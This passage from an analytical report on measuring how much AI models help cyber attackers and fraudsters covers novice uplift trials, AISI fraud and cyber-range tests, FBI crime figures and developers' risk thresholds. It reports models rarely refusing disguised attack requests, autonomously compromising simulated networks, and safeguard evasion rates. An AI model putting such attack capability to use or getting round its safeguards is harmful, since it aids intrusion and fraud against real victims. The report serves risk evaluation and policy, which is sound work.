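RAND published the trial in May 2026. Less than a month later it published a second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers tested newer AI on the same challenges. They used the programming agent Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and model access cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and their only other help was minimal supervision to deal with hung processes.

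In the first study, even fairly technical people with chatbots almost never completed the harder challenges in eight hours. The later study used newer models, with capabilities as of April 2026 instead of August 2025, and ran them as agents that could run commands and react to the results without a person copying text back and forth. RAND changed both at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

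The second study, unlike the first, wasn't a randomised trial. RAND's own researchers operated the agent, so the claim that anybody who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a reasonable one given how little the researchers contributed. If so, the uplift for such a person would be close to 100 percentage points on the harder challenges, where almost nobody in the control group succeeded. That figure is an upper estimate, because solving a challenge doesn't show how often the agent would solve it again.

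At least one run also had an advantage that the human participants didn't. Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved time and money. They interpret this as a sign that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. It also means the run didn't independently test what that model could do from scratch.

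The two studies show how quickly a measurement of uplift can go out of date. An evaluator who read only the May report might have concluded that AI did little for novices and given technical intrusion less weight. The June report reuses the same challenges, so it doesn't extend the evidence to new areas. Sperisen and colleagues point out that offence-only tests ignore the help defenders get from AI, and they recommend adding people who try to detect and stop the attack. This makes a test more expensive, and its results will depend on how good those defenders are.

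### Tasks that a novice might attempt

A "script kiddie" is a low-skilled attacker who takes easy opportunities, typically using someone else's code. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues measured how much code written by mid-2025 models helps these attackers. The researchers built eight tasks from five ATT&CK tactics, choosing ones that need few resources and that a novice might realistically attempt. Experts checked that each step was feasible.

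In one part of the study, which involved no attackers, the researchers gave ten models the tasks as a series of harmless-looking steps. The models rarely refused, even when they recognised the safety problem in a separate test, and most produced functionally complete code. These results concern the models' willingness and the quality of their code, but don't by themselves measure uplift.

The other part did have a baseline. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, using either code from a model or the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

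A second analysis, which combined the effects from each task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result wasn't statistically significant. Che and colleagues attribute this to the study having only eight tasks. Testing another hundred novices on the same eight tasks would provide more information about those tasks but little about how the effect varies across others.

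The study used tasks within a novice's reach, which avoided the floor effect that RAND encountered but means the study can't show whether models open up harder attacks. It covers five of ATT&CK's current 15 tactics and leaves out fraud that requires no intrusion. Its main result is measured in steps, and an extra step doesn't always lead to a completed attack, so the result is compatible with RAND's finding that novices gained most near the beginning.

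Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the best performers when they had it. Some of this may be regression to the mean. If the researchers identified weaker performers by their results without the code, some of them had just had a bad attempt and would have improved on the next one even without the code.

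Data from a hacking competition suggest the opposite. Hack The Box, which runs cyber security challenges, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges over three days. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The competition was not a randomised trial, so the teams with AI may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that novices always gain most, especially if they have to direct the AI or judge its work.

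### Conversations about fraud

The AISI tests of romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft cover offences that RAND and *Script Kiddie Uplift* leave out. Mai and colleagues chose the three scenarios for their prevalence and impact. Romance fraud, for example, costs British victims £106 million a year. The researchers also wanted the scenarios to differ in the type of victim, the length of contact and the technical skill required.

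Each scenario has six stages: planning, gathering information about a target, falsifying an identity or document, engaging the victim, evading detection, and scaling up. The researchers wrote two prompts for each stage, so each conversation had 12 prompts. Each conversation had an openly criminal version and an innocent-sounding one, with variants for a non-technical individual, a technical individual and an organised group. The prompts were fixed, whereas a real offender would adapt each question to the previous answer.

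In the test, 14 models gave 20,088 responses. Another language model graded each response on two six-point scales, one for whether an offender could use it directly and one for whether it offered more than an ordinary web search.

| Grade | Directly usable material | Information beyond web search |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: refusal, or generic information | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| 4–6: ready-to-use material, or detailed guidance and better | 5.6% | 7.5% |

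Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave limited practical help, but acknowledge that they had no measured web-search baseline and relied on experts' intuition about what a person could find. Because nobody attempted the tasks without a model or used the answers to carry out a simulated fraud, the test measured the quality of answers, not uplift.

A model may get a low grade because it knew too little or because it refused. In the identity theft scenario, the average grade for usable material was 1.17 when the prompts were openly criminal and 1.89 when they sounded innocent, so refusals explain part of the low scores. Two models that had been altered to remove their safeguards reached grade 4 or higher in 22.5% of responses. Both were much smaller than the leading commercial models, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The test didn't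 include a leading model with its safeguards removed, so its results don't measure how useful one would be to a fraudster.

The type of offender described in the prompts made little difference to the answers. Novices and organised groups could still gain different amounts from them, since the same draft message might save an experienced scammer ten minutes but give a beginner something he couldn't have written.

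The scenarios leave out some common offences, such as document forgery, which accounts for 30% of false applications for bank accounts. The tests cover only text, although much reported AI fraud uses synthetic images or video. None of the six stages is devoted to moving or laundering the money afterwards, which is a separate tactic in F3 and the subject of a growing number of criminal tutorials.

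### Autonomous attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests how far models can get in an attack without human help, partly in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists cyber ranges among its agent tasks and treats studies of human uplift as a separate method.

AISI also has a suite of 95 narrower tasks in subjects such as reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), web exploitation, cryptography and vulnerability research, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks in April 2026. No model could solve tasks at that level before April 2025.

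Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May, the best models had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks that AISI uses to track how long a job AI can do alone. This was true even with a limit on how much text the models could process. These tasks can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one when success rates are this high, so the ranges have become more informative.

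AISI built its first two ranges to require many different skills in sequence. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, a later range, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has much stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route.

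| Results published | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Completed 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |
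| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed no attempt |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10, from about 26% to 88%. The apparent improvement on The Last Ones between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be chance.

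The longer trend is much clearer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same amount of computing, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Allowing the models ten times as much computing improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator. A test that limits computing may therefore understate what an attacker who can afford more could get from the same model.

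Steps are an uneven measure of progress because some take much longer than others. The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps represented only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours an expert would need for all 32 (43%). AISI later raised the 14-hour estimate to 20. An early obstacle can also prevent a test from measuring what a model could do in later steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office network, so the attempt did not test its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

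On Zero Energy, the models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for its fastest run. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure.

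This is strong evidence of autonomous ability, but it has important limits. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

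The ranges don't measure uplift, because they have no comparison group of people. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, which an ordinary user can't do. A simple formula shows what is missing. Let *m* be the model's success rate when it works alone, and *q* the chance that an attacker can get it to do the work. If attackers who can't do so fall back on their own methods, then

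*p*₁ = *q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀, and therefore uplift = *q* × (*m* − *p*₀).

In an invented example, a model always succeeds, so *m* = 1. A novice with a baseline of 1% and a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards has an uplift of about 10 points. A professional group with a baseline of 80% and a 50% chance of getting past them has about the same uplift. The group may gain more from the time it saves, which the formula leaves out. The range provides an estimate of *m*, but estimating *q* requires safeguard tests, and estimating *p*₀ requires testing people without the model.

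For open-weight models, *q* can be close to 1, since users can remove the safeguards or download a version with them already removed. These models were not far behind closed models in 2026. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier.

The ranges cover finding a way through a network, gaining higher permissions, moving between machines and, in Cooling Tower, interfering with industrial equipment. AISI describes the first two as small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered, so a model doesn't have to get in by deceiving an employee. Zero Energy has no real users either, and it excludes the cloud services that most organisations rely on. No range requires the model to sell stolen data or otherwise profit from it. None of the other tests described here focuses on payment-card fraud, although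 carding and identity theft together are the largest subject in Radware's collection of tutorials. The closest is AISI's identity theft scenario, which has no measured baseline.

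## How criminal emphasis differs from the uplift that matters for risk

One way to choose attack areas is to follow criminal emphasis, the share of attention that offenders give each area in what they teach, discuss or do. Payment-card fraud would then be a priority. The argument for choosing tasks in proportion to criminal emphasis has three premises:

1. The subjects that offenders teach most are roughly the crimes they commit most.
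2. The crimes they commit most cause the most harm.
3. AI adds harm in proportion to the criminal activity that already exists.

If all three were true, an evaluator could base the mix of tasks directly on a count of tutorials. Official crime figures allow a rough test. Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than the year before.

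### From what offenders teach to what they do

The best defence of the first premise is that tutorial writers have a reason to follow demand, since a guide to a crime that nobody commits would bring them no reputation or customers.

However, the complaint figures don't match the tutorials well. Identity theft and card and cheque fraud together made up 5% of the complaints in 2025, but 38% of Radware's tutorials a year later. Part of the gap exists because the two sources count different things. Cardholders who get a refund from their bank have little reason to complain to the FBI, and offenders use stolen identities in crimes that the FBI files under other headings. Radware's forums also serve offenders outside the United States.

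Investment fraud is harder to reconcile with the premise. Its costliest form uses cryptocurrency, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force victims of human trafficking to do the work. Such an enterprise can train its own workers and gains nothing by publishing its scripts. A crime can therefore become very large even when its methods are seldom taught in public.

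### From what offenders do to the harm it causes

The table shows seven of the FBI's 26 crime types. Spoofing means faking the sender of a message. In business email compromise, an offender poses as a manager or supplier to make a company send money. The percentages and averages are calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Crime type | Share of complaints | Reported losses | Share of losses | Average loss per complaint |
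|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 19.0% | $216 million | 1.0% | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 8.8% | $122 million | 0.6% | $1,400 |
| Investment fraud | 7.2% | $8,649 million | 41.4% | $118,500 |
| Identity theft | 3.1% | $186 million | 0.9% | $5,900 |
| Business email compromise | 2.5% | $3,047 million | 14.6% | $123,000 |
| Card and cheque fraud | 1.9% | $283 million | 1.4% | $15,100 |
| Ransomware | 0.4% | $32 million | 0.2% | $9,000 |

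Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints but accounted for only 1% of the losses, a mismatch that Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) also points out. Only investment fraud and personal data breaches are among the five largest types by both complaints and losses. Card and cheque fraud ranks tenth by loss in IC3's data.

The premise that common crimes are also the costly ones fits the data better when the categories are broader. Fraud of all kinds produced 45% of the complaints and 85% of the losses. The narrow categories may also understate the harm from phishing, since a phishing message can be the first step in a crime listed elsewhere in the table, such as business email compromise.

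Dollar losses are also an incomplete measure of harm. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish intimate images of the victim. Over 11,000 came from people under 20, whose reported losses totaled about $1.3 million. That total doesn't include most of the harm the crime did to them.

The ransomware figure is too low for a different reason. It normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and some victims report no loss. The FBI calls the figure artificially low. A hospital that cancelled operations for a week could appear in these statistics as a complaint with zero loss.

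Annual statistics are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an attack on a power grid would cost $50 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Its expected cost is $500 million a year, slightly more than the $469 million that Americans reported losing to identity theft and card and cheque fraud in 2025. But there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that ten years of records would contain no such attack.

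### From existing harm to added harm

Let *H* be the yearly harm from an attack area without AI, and *g* the proportion by which AI increases it. Then

added harm = *g* × *H*.

The third premise holds if *g* is the same in every area. If it varies, a small area can matter more than a large one. In a hypothetical example, AI adds $20 million of harm by increasing it 2% in an area with $1 billion of existing harm, but adds $90 million by multiplying it by ten in an area with only $10 million. The formula fails for an attack that nobody could carry out before, because existing harm is zero and the calculation therefore gives zero added harm however much AI helps.

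Existing criminal businesses may be the best placed to use AI, because they already have lists of victims, accounts to receive the money and people to move it. Hughes and colleagues' forum study supports this, since most of the businesses that adopted AI had relied on automation for years. This shows that AI use is more likely where crime already exists, but it doesn't establish the premise that AI increases each crime by the same proportion.

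The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints from 2025 as containing AI-related information. They involved losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses. That percentage varied by crime, which suggests that offenders used AI unevenly. It was 7.3% for investment fraud, 4.8% for phishing and spoofing, 1.0% for business email compromise, 0.9% for identity theft and 0.6% for card and cheque fraud.

These figures can't measure *g*, because a victim may lose money to a scam that involved AI but would have worked without it. They also depend on what victims notice. Someone who sees a fake video of a celebrity may suspect AI, while a cardholder seldom sees how the thief worked. The FBI believes that many investment victims don't realise how much AI was involved. The differences between crimes could therefore be partly or even mostly due to how visible the AI was, but they don't support the idea that *g*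 is constant.

### Bottlenecks, difficult work and scale

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, propose a different way to choose. They wrote the paper at Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular. They recommend testing capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker's ability to cause harm, and these usually belong to one of three kinds:

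- Capabilities that remove a bottleneck, a stage that stops or slows most attackers.
- Capabilities that deal with the hardest part of the work.
- Capabilities that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

The hardest part of an attack, the part that stops the attackers and the part that changes the attack's scale can each require a different capability. A group of skilled intruders might write its own exploits, the hardest part of its work, but fail because no member can write a convincing message in the victim's language. Sending ten thousand such messages is not difficult, but it changes the scale of the attack.

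Gekker and colleagues explain their method through an example in which someone must decide whether to allow an AI system's deployment. The worry is that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. The first step is to define the decision. Here, it concerns only the coming year and one jurisdiction, and experts will study the results beforehand. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluators can leave out attacks on nuclear plants.

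Next, the decision-maker narrows the threat to insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure's operators. This removes several capabilities from the list, because these developers can already program, know something about the infrastructure and work inside its network. A model that writes ordinary code or researches the target from outside would help them little.

Gekker and colleagues therefore choose lateral movement, combined with the ability to keep running malicious code. The system crosses their threshold if its code can move through the network and cause damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. The evaluators can run the code against the security products that infrastructure in the jurisdiction uses or will adopt within the year, because code that basic protection would stop is unlikely to do harm there.

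Lateral movement was the best predictor of a high risk score, but it was rare among the accounts that Anthropic banned, so evaluators who chose test areas by how often criminals use them would give it low priority.

The example also shows how much the result depends on the attacker. If the decision-maker worried about outsiders instead, the bottleneck could be getting into the network or learning how the equipment works. An evaluator therefore can't apply one list of bottlenecks to every attacker.

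This dependence is also a weakness, because someone has to know where attackers get stuck. Gekker and colleagues identify lateral movement as an obstacle by reasoning, not by observing insiders who tried and failed, and they leave experimental validation of their guidelines to future work. If the reasoning is wrong, evaluators will measure a step that was never an obstacle. Tutorials and crime records are useful here, since beginners' complaints and repeated requests for help are evidence of where people get stuck.

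### Lukošiūtė and Swanda on real-world risk

A benchmark measures how reliably a model performs a task, but not whether attackers would use the model or how much damage they would do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco Systems, therefore divides risk assessment into three parts: identifying a specific misuse, estimating how often attackers would adopt it, and estimating the impact if they did.

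In the framework, adoption depends on the model's performance and four other factors. An attacker is more likely to use AI if it cuts costs, allows many attacks at once, requires little skill, or gets past existing defences at least as well as current methods. Impact depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it turns more people into attackers.

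Lukošiūtė and Swanda apply this to phishing emails. AI makes them cheaper and quicker to write, and anyone can use it. But the FBI did not receive notably more phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, than in 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. If losing free domain names reduces phishing so sharply, writing the emails is probably not the bottleneck.

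Cormac Herley proposed in 2012 that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most susceptible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes would measure something those scammers don't want.

This evidence is suggestive, but the figures end in 2024, and the number of reports can stay level while each attack becomes more successful. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that adoption may simply be gradual. Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, but this doesn't resolve the question because the recipient of a well-written message can't tell whether AI wrote it.

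Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote their own test of 100 prompts based on ATT&CK techniques. Each prompt asks, without revealing the purpose, for help with one small technical task that an attacker might bring to an assistant during an operation. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% to 99% of these prompts and answered 33% to 55% of them correctly. When the requests revealed the malicious purpose, the models complied with 64% to 81%.

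Although the models almost never refused and were right about half the time, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. They reasoned that this kind of help speeds up known techniques but doesn't allow dramatic scaling or let a complete novice carry out a whole attack. They warned that better models could change the assessment. RAND's 2026 tests of Claude Code have since made the point about novices out of date, at least for practice challenges.

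Lukošiūtė and Swanda picked techniques that suited detailed questions and automatic scoring, which left gaps that matter for choosing areas. Their test has 23 prompts on avoiding defences but none on Initial Access, which includes phishing, or on lateral movement, the capability that Gekker and colleagues chose in their example. Lukošiūtė and Swanda call their coverage incomplete and their results preliminary.

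Lukošiūtė and Swanda support estimating adoption and impact before building a test. Their paper doesn't support sampling attack areas in proportion to how common each crime is. Phishing is the most frequently reported crime in the FBI's figures, but they use it as an example of an area where AI's ability to write may change little.

They also respond to the objection that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. They agree that frameworks like theirs are incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection is strongest for abilities that improve quickly, as vulnerability discovery did in 2026.

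### Four attack areas under both rules

Applied to four attack areas, the two rules give roughly these results. (The placements are judgements from the evidence above, and none of the sources ranks the four areas this way.)

| Attack area | In proportion to criminal emphasis | By bottlenecks, difficulty and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Card and identity fraud | The most tasks | A few tasks on cashing out and passing as the victim |
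| Phishing | Many tasks, mostly on writing messages | Tasks on long conversations, voice impersonation and automation |
| Vulnerability discovery | Few tasks | Many tasks, especially on unknown flaws in well-protected software |
| Attacks on industrial control systems | Almost none | Tasks on whichever step stops the attacker in question |

In card fraud, stolen data is cheap to buy, so a model that explains how the trade works doesn't remove an obstacle. Cashing out is harder, and Radware thought AI still fell short there. Running a small set of cash-out tasks on each new model would show when AI no longer falls short.

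For identity fraud, persuasion may be the step to test. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $360 million, or roughly $77,000 each. It also links to a warning about offenders who pose as a bank's support staff. Tasks that test this kind of persuasion would have to include a conversation and would overlap with phishing tasks.

Phishing remains important under the second rule, but for different tasks. If Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right, offenders can already produce a single well-written email. The FBI describes investment scammers using AI to produce thousands of conversations that each look different to the victim. Suppose a scammer could previously deal with 20 victims at a time and can now deal with 2,000. The conversations may be no more persuasive, but the scammer's time now barely limits the number of victims.

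Vulnerability discovery barely appears in the FBI's figures, which have no category for it, and the victim of a data breach may never find out which flaw the intruder used. Under the second rule, it belongs near the top because it needs rare expertise and one flaw in popular software can expose many victims. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

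These are OpenAI's own figures, and its experts operated the model, so the figures don't show what an ordinary offender would gain. Defenders benefit too. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, which prevent attackers from using the flaws on updated machines. The results are very good evidence that the capability exists, but much weaker evidence about how much harm it would add.

Attacks on industrial control systems have no category in the FBI's list either, and a designer who followed criminal emphasis would probably leave them out. Their possible severity is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't identify the bottleneck, which depends on the attacker. An engineer at a water plant already understands its pumps, so a test for the engineer should concentrate on the network. An outsider with good hacking skills may have no idea which settings are dangerous, and in that case the test should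 concentrate on the equipment.

### Small harms in large numbers

There is still a case for testing common crime, even though the three premises fail. Americans reported $17.7 billion in losses to online fraud in 2025. If AI increased that by 5%, the extra $885 million would exceed the reported losses from phishing, identity theft, and card and cheque fraud combined. The harm is also severe for many individuals. The FBI counted 12,444 people aged 60 or over who lost more than $100,000 each.

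The true losses are probably much larger, because many victims never report. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026) describes estimates by the Consumer Federation of America for all losses, losses involving cryptocurrency and losses from AI-enabled fraud, each about 7.1 times the FBI's figure. The federation therefore seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by a single factor. That can't show which crimes victims are least likely to report, so it doesn't change how the areas compare.

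Low-skilled offenders are also numerous, so a small benefit to each can add up. If a model helped each of 50,000 scammers defraud one more victim a year, losses would rise by about $1 billion a year, based on the FBI's average loss of $20,699 per complaint. An uplift study with a few dozen participants could easily miss such a small effect per person.

The rule from Gekker and colleagues can accommodate this, because one of its three kinds is scaling. The UK AI Security Institute already applies similar reasoning to ordinary crime. Its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes first identifying areas of criminal use, then looking for the critical stages where AI could increase offenders' success, including by helping them automate crimes and attempt them against more people.

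The remaining disagreement is about which harms should count. Someone who adds up losses will want to test for scams that take $20,000 each from 50,000 people, while someone who wants to prevent catastrophes will set such scams aside, even if their total is as large as the damage from one attack on a power grid.

### Which harms official thresholds count

AI developers have mostly chosen to prioritise severe events. Their frontier AI frameworks, which are published policies for managing serious risks, set thresholds at which a model needs further tests or stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the frameworks of six member companies.

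The Frontier Model Forum says threat modelling typically begins with the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure or major economic damage from data breaches. Developers can draw on past catastrophes such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. They then work backwards to the bottlenecks where AI might help attackers. This is close to Gekker and colleagues' method, except that it first applies a minimum level of severity.

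The thresholds in the table were current in January 2026.

| Developer | Harm or ability that the cyber threshold describes | Fraud at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale | Not mentioned |
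| Meta | Automatically breaking into a well-protected company network; automatically finding and exploiting critical unknown flaws; widespread economic damage through long-form fraud and scams | Included |
| Microsoft | At its "high" level, helping low- to medium-skilled people carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Not mentioned; help with low-level phishing is at the "medium" level |
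| OpenAI | At its "high" level, automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Not mentioned |

Meta is the only one of the six whose threshold explicitly includes fraud at scale. It treats widespread economic damage from many scams as a separate outcome, alongside break-ins and software flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold might also be read to include fraud, since many small losses can add up to a large expected harm, but it concerns "high impact cyber attacks", a description that hardly fits a romance scam.

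The Frontier Model Forum lists social engineering among the skills that current evaluations test, but not among the abilities that strongly suggest a model has crossed a threshold. That shorter list consists of attack planning, discovering unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining higher permissions, and attacking well-protected targets autonomously. A developer could therefore test how well a model writes phishing messages and still give the result little weight when deciding whether to release the model.

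However, the forum lists as an open question how to define uplift that accumulates across many novice attackers, as opposed to uplift that lets a single actor carry out one large attack. Counting the accumulated harm would bring ordinary fraud much closer to the thresholds.

OpenAI explains its choice more explicitly. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Online fraud is plausible, the FBI measures it every year, and its total losses may be severe. But fraud existed long before AI, its losses build up over months, and banks can sometimes recover the money, so it probably fails the last two criteria.

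These criteria determine which results lead to stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the company's "critical" cyber level. The company defined this as a model that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Helping with scams, however extensively, would not have triggered that level. OpenAI bans accounts it catches running scams, but its cyber thresholds don't make a model's release depend on whether it can help with them.

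The criteria may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the break-in at Hugging Face, though that incident gives the company little reason to add fraud to the criteria.

Vague wording makes the thresholds harder to apply even to the harms they cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve developers and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The policies often used words such as "severe" without attaching a measurable condition. Most developers also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside their predefined categories, so a new kind of mass fraud could grow for some time before anyone had to test for it.

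These policies now have some legal force. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their policies and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a policy that meets set criteria.

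The EU code, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It describes cyber offence in terms of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. Fraud is not one of the four, although a developer or regulator could argue that scams aimed at millions of people count as harmful manipulation.

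## Choosing and weighting the areas

After settling which harms count, an evaluator must still decide how many tasks to write for each area, such as phishing or power grids. A search found no evaluation that combines criminal tutorials with CyBOK. The closest is the fraud test by Mai and colleagues, which has tasks for each stage of an offence. Other published methods start from incident records, descriptions of attackers or estimates of harm in dollars.

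### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares its method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and the paper proposes tracking what it costs an attacker to carry out a basket of typical attacks. If AI makes an expensive stage of an attack cheap, more people can afford to carry it out.

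To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber-attacks, along with Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and a CSIS database of significant incidents. They then selected attack types by three criteria:

- Prevalence: how often the attack appears in real incidents.
- Severity: how much money, data or service the victim could lose.
- Likely benefit from AI: whether AI could give attackers new skills, or let them work faster or on a larger scale.

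This produced seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, SQL injection, zero-day attacks, man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting traffic between two parties) and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page that other people visit).

Rodriguez and colleagues give no formula for combining their three criteria, so another team could apply them and get a different list. The attack types also overlap, since one intrusion may begin with phishing and continue with malware. Payment-card fraud and romance scams are missing, probably in part because the records of AI use cover what known advanced persistent threat groups did with Gemini, and those groups are not representative of ordinary fraudsters.

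Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for each attack's bottlenecks. They drew up a list from Mandiant's data, then checked it with ten offensive-security experts at Google. The experts estimated the cost of repeating 13 high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage, the WannaCry ransomware and the Equifax data breach. Each expert took two attacks and estimated, for every stage of the kill chain, how many days a Google specialist of median skill would need without AI and what the attacker would have to buy. A second expert reviewed or independently estimated each case. The researchers converted the days to money using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

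| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. A single case can change these figures substantially. Without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share falls from 17.6% to 11%.

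The 10% rule is also lenient. Seven equally costly stages would each account for about 14% of the total, so a stage can cost less than average and still count as a bottleneck. The cost estimates are also for specialists, and a novice may never manage a step that takes a specialist a day. The estimates are therefore better evidence of where AI could save skilled attackers money than of where it could enable unskilled people to carry out attacks.

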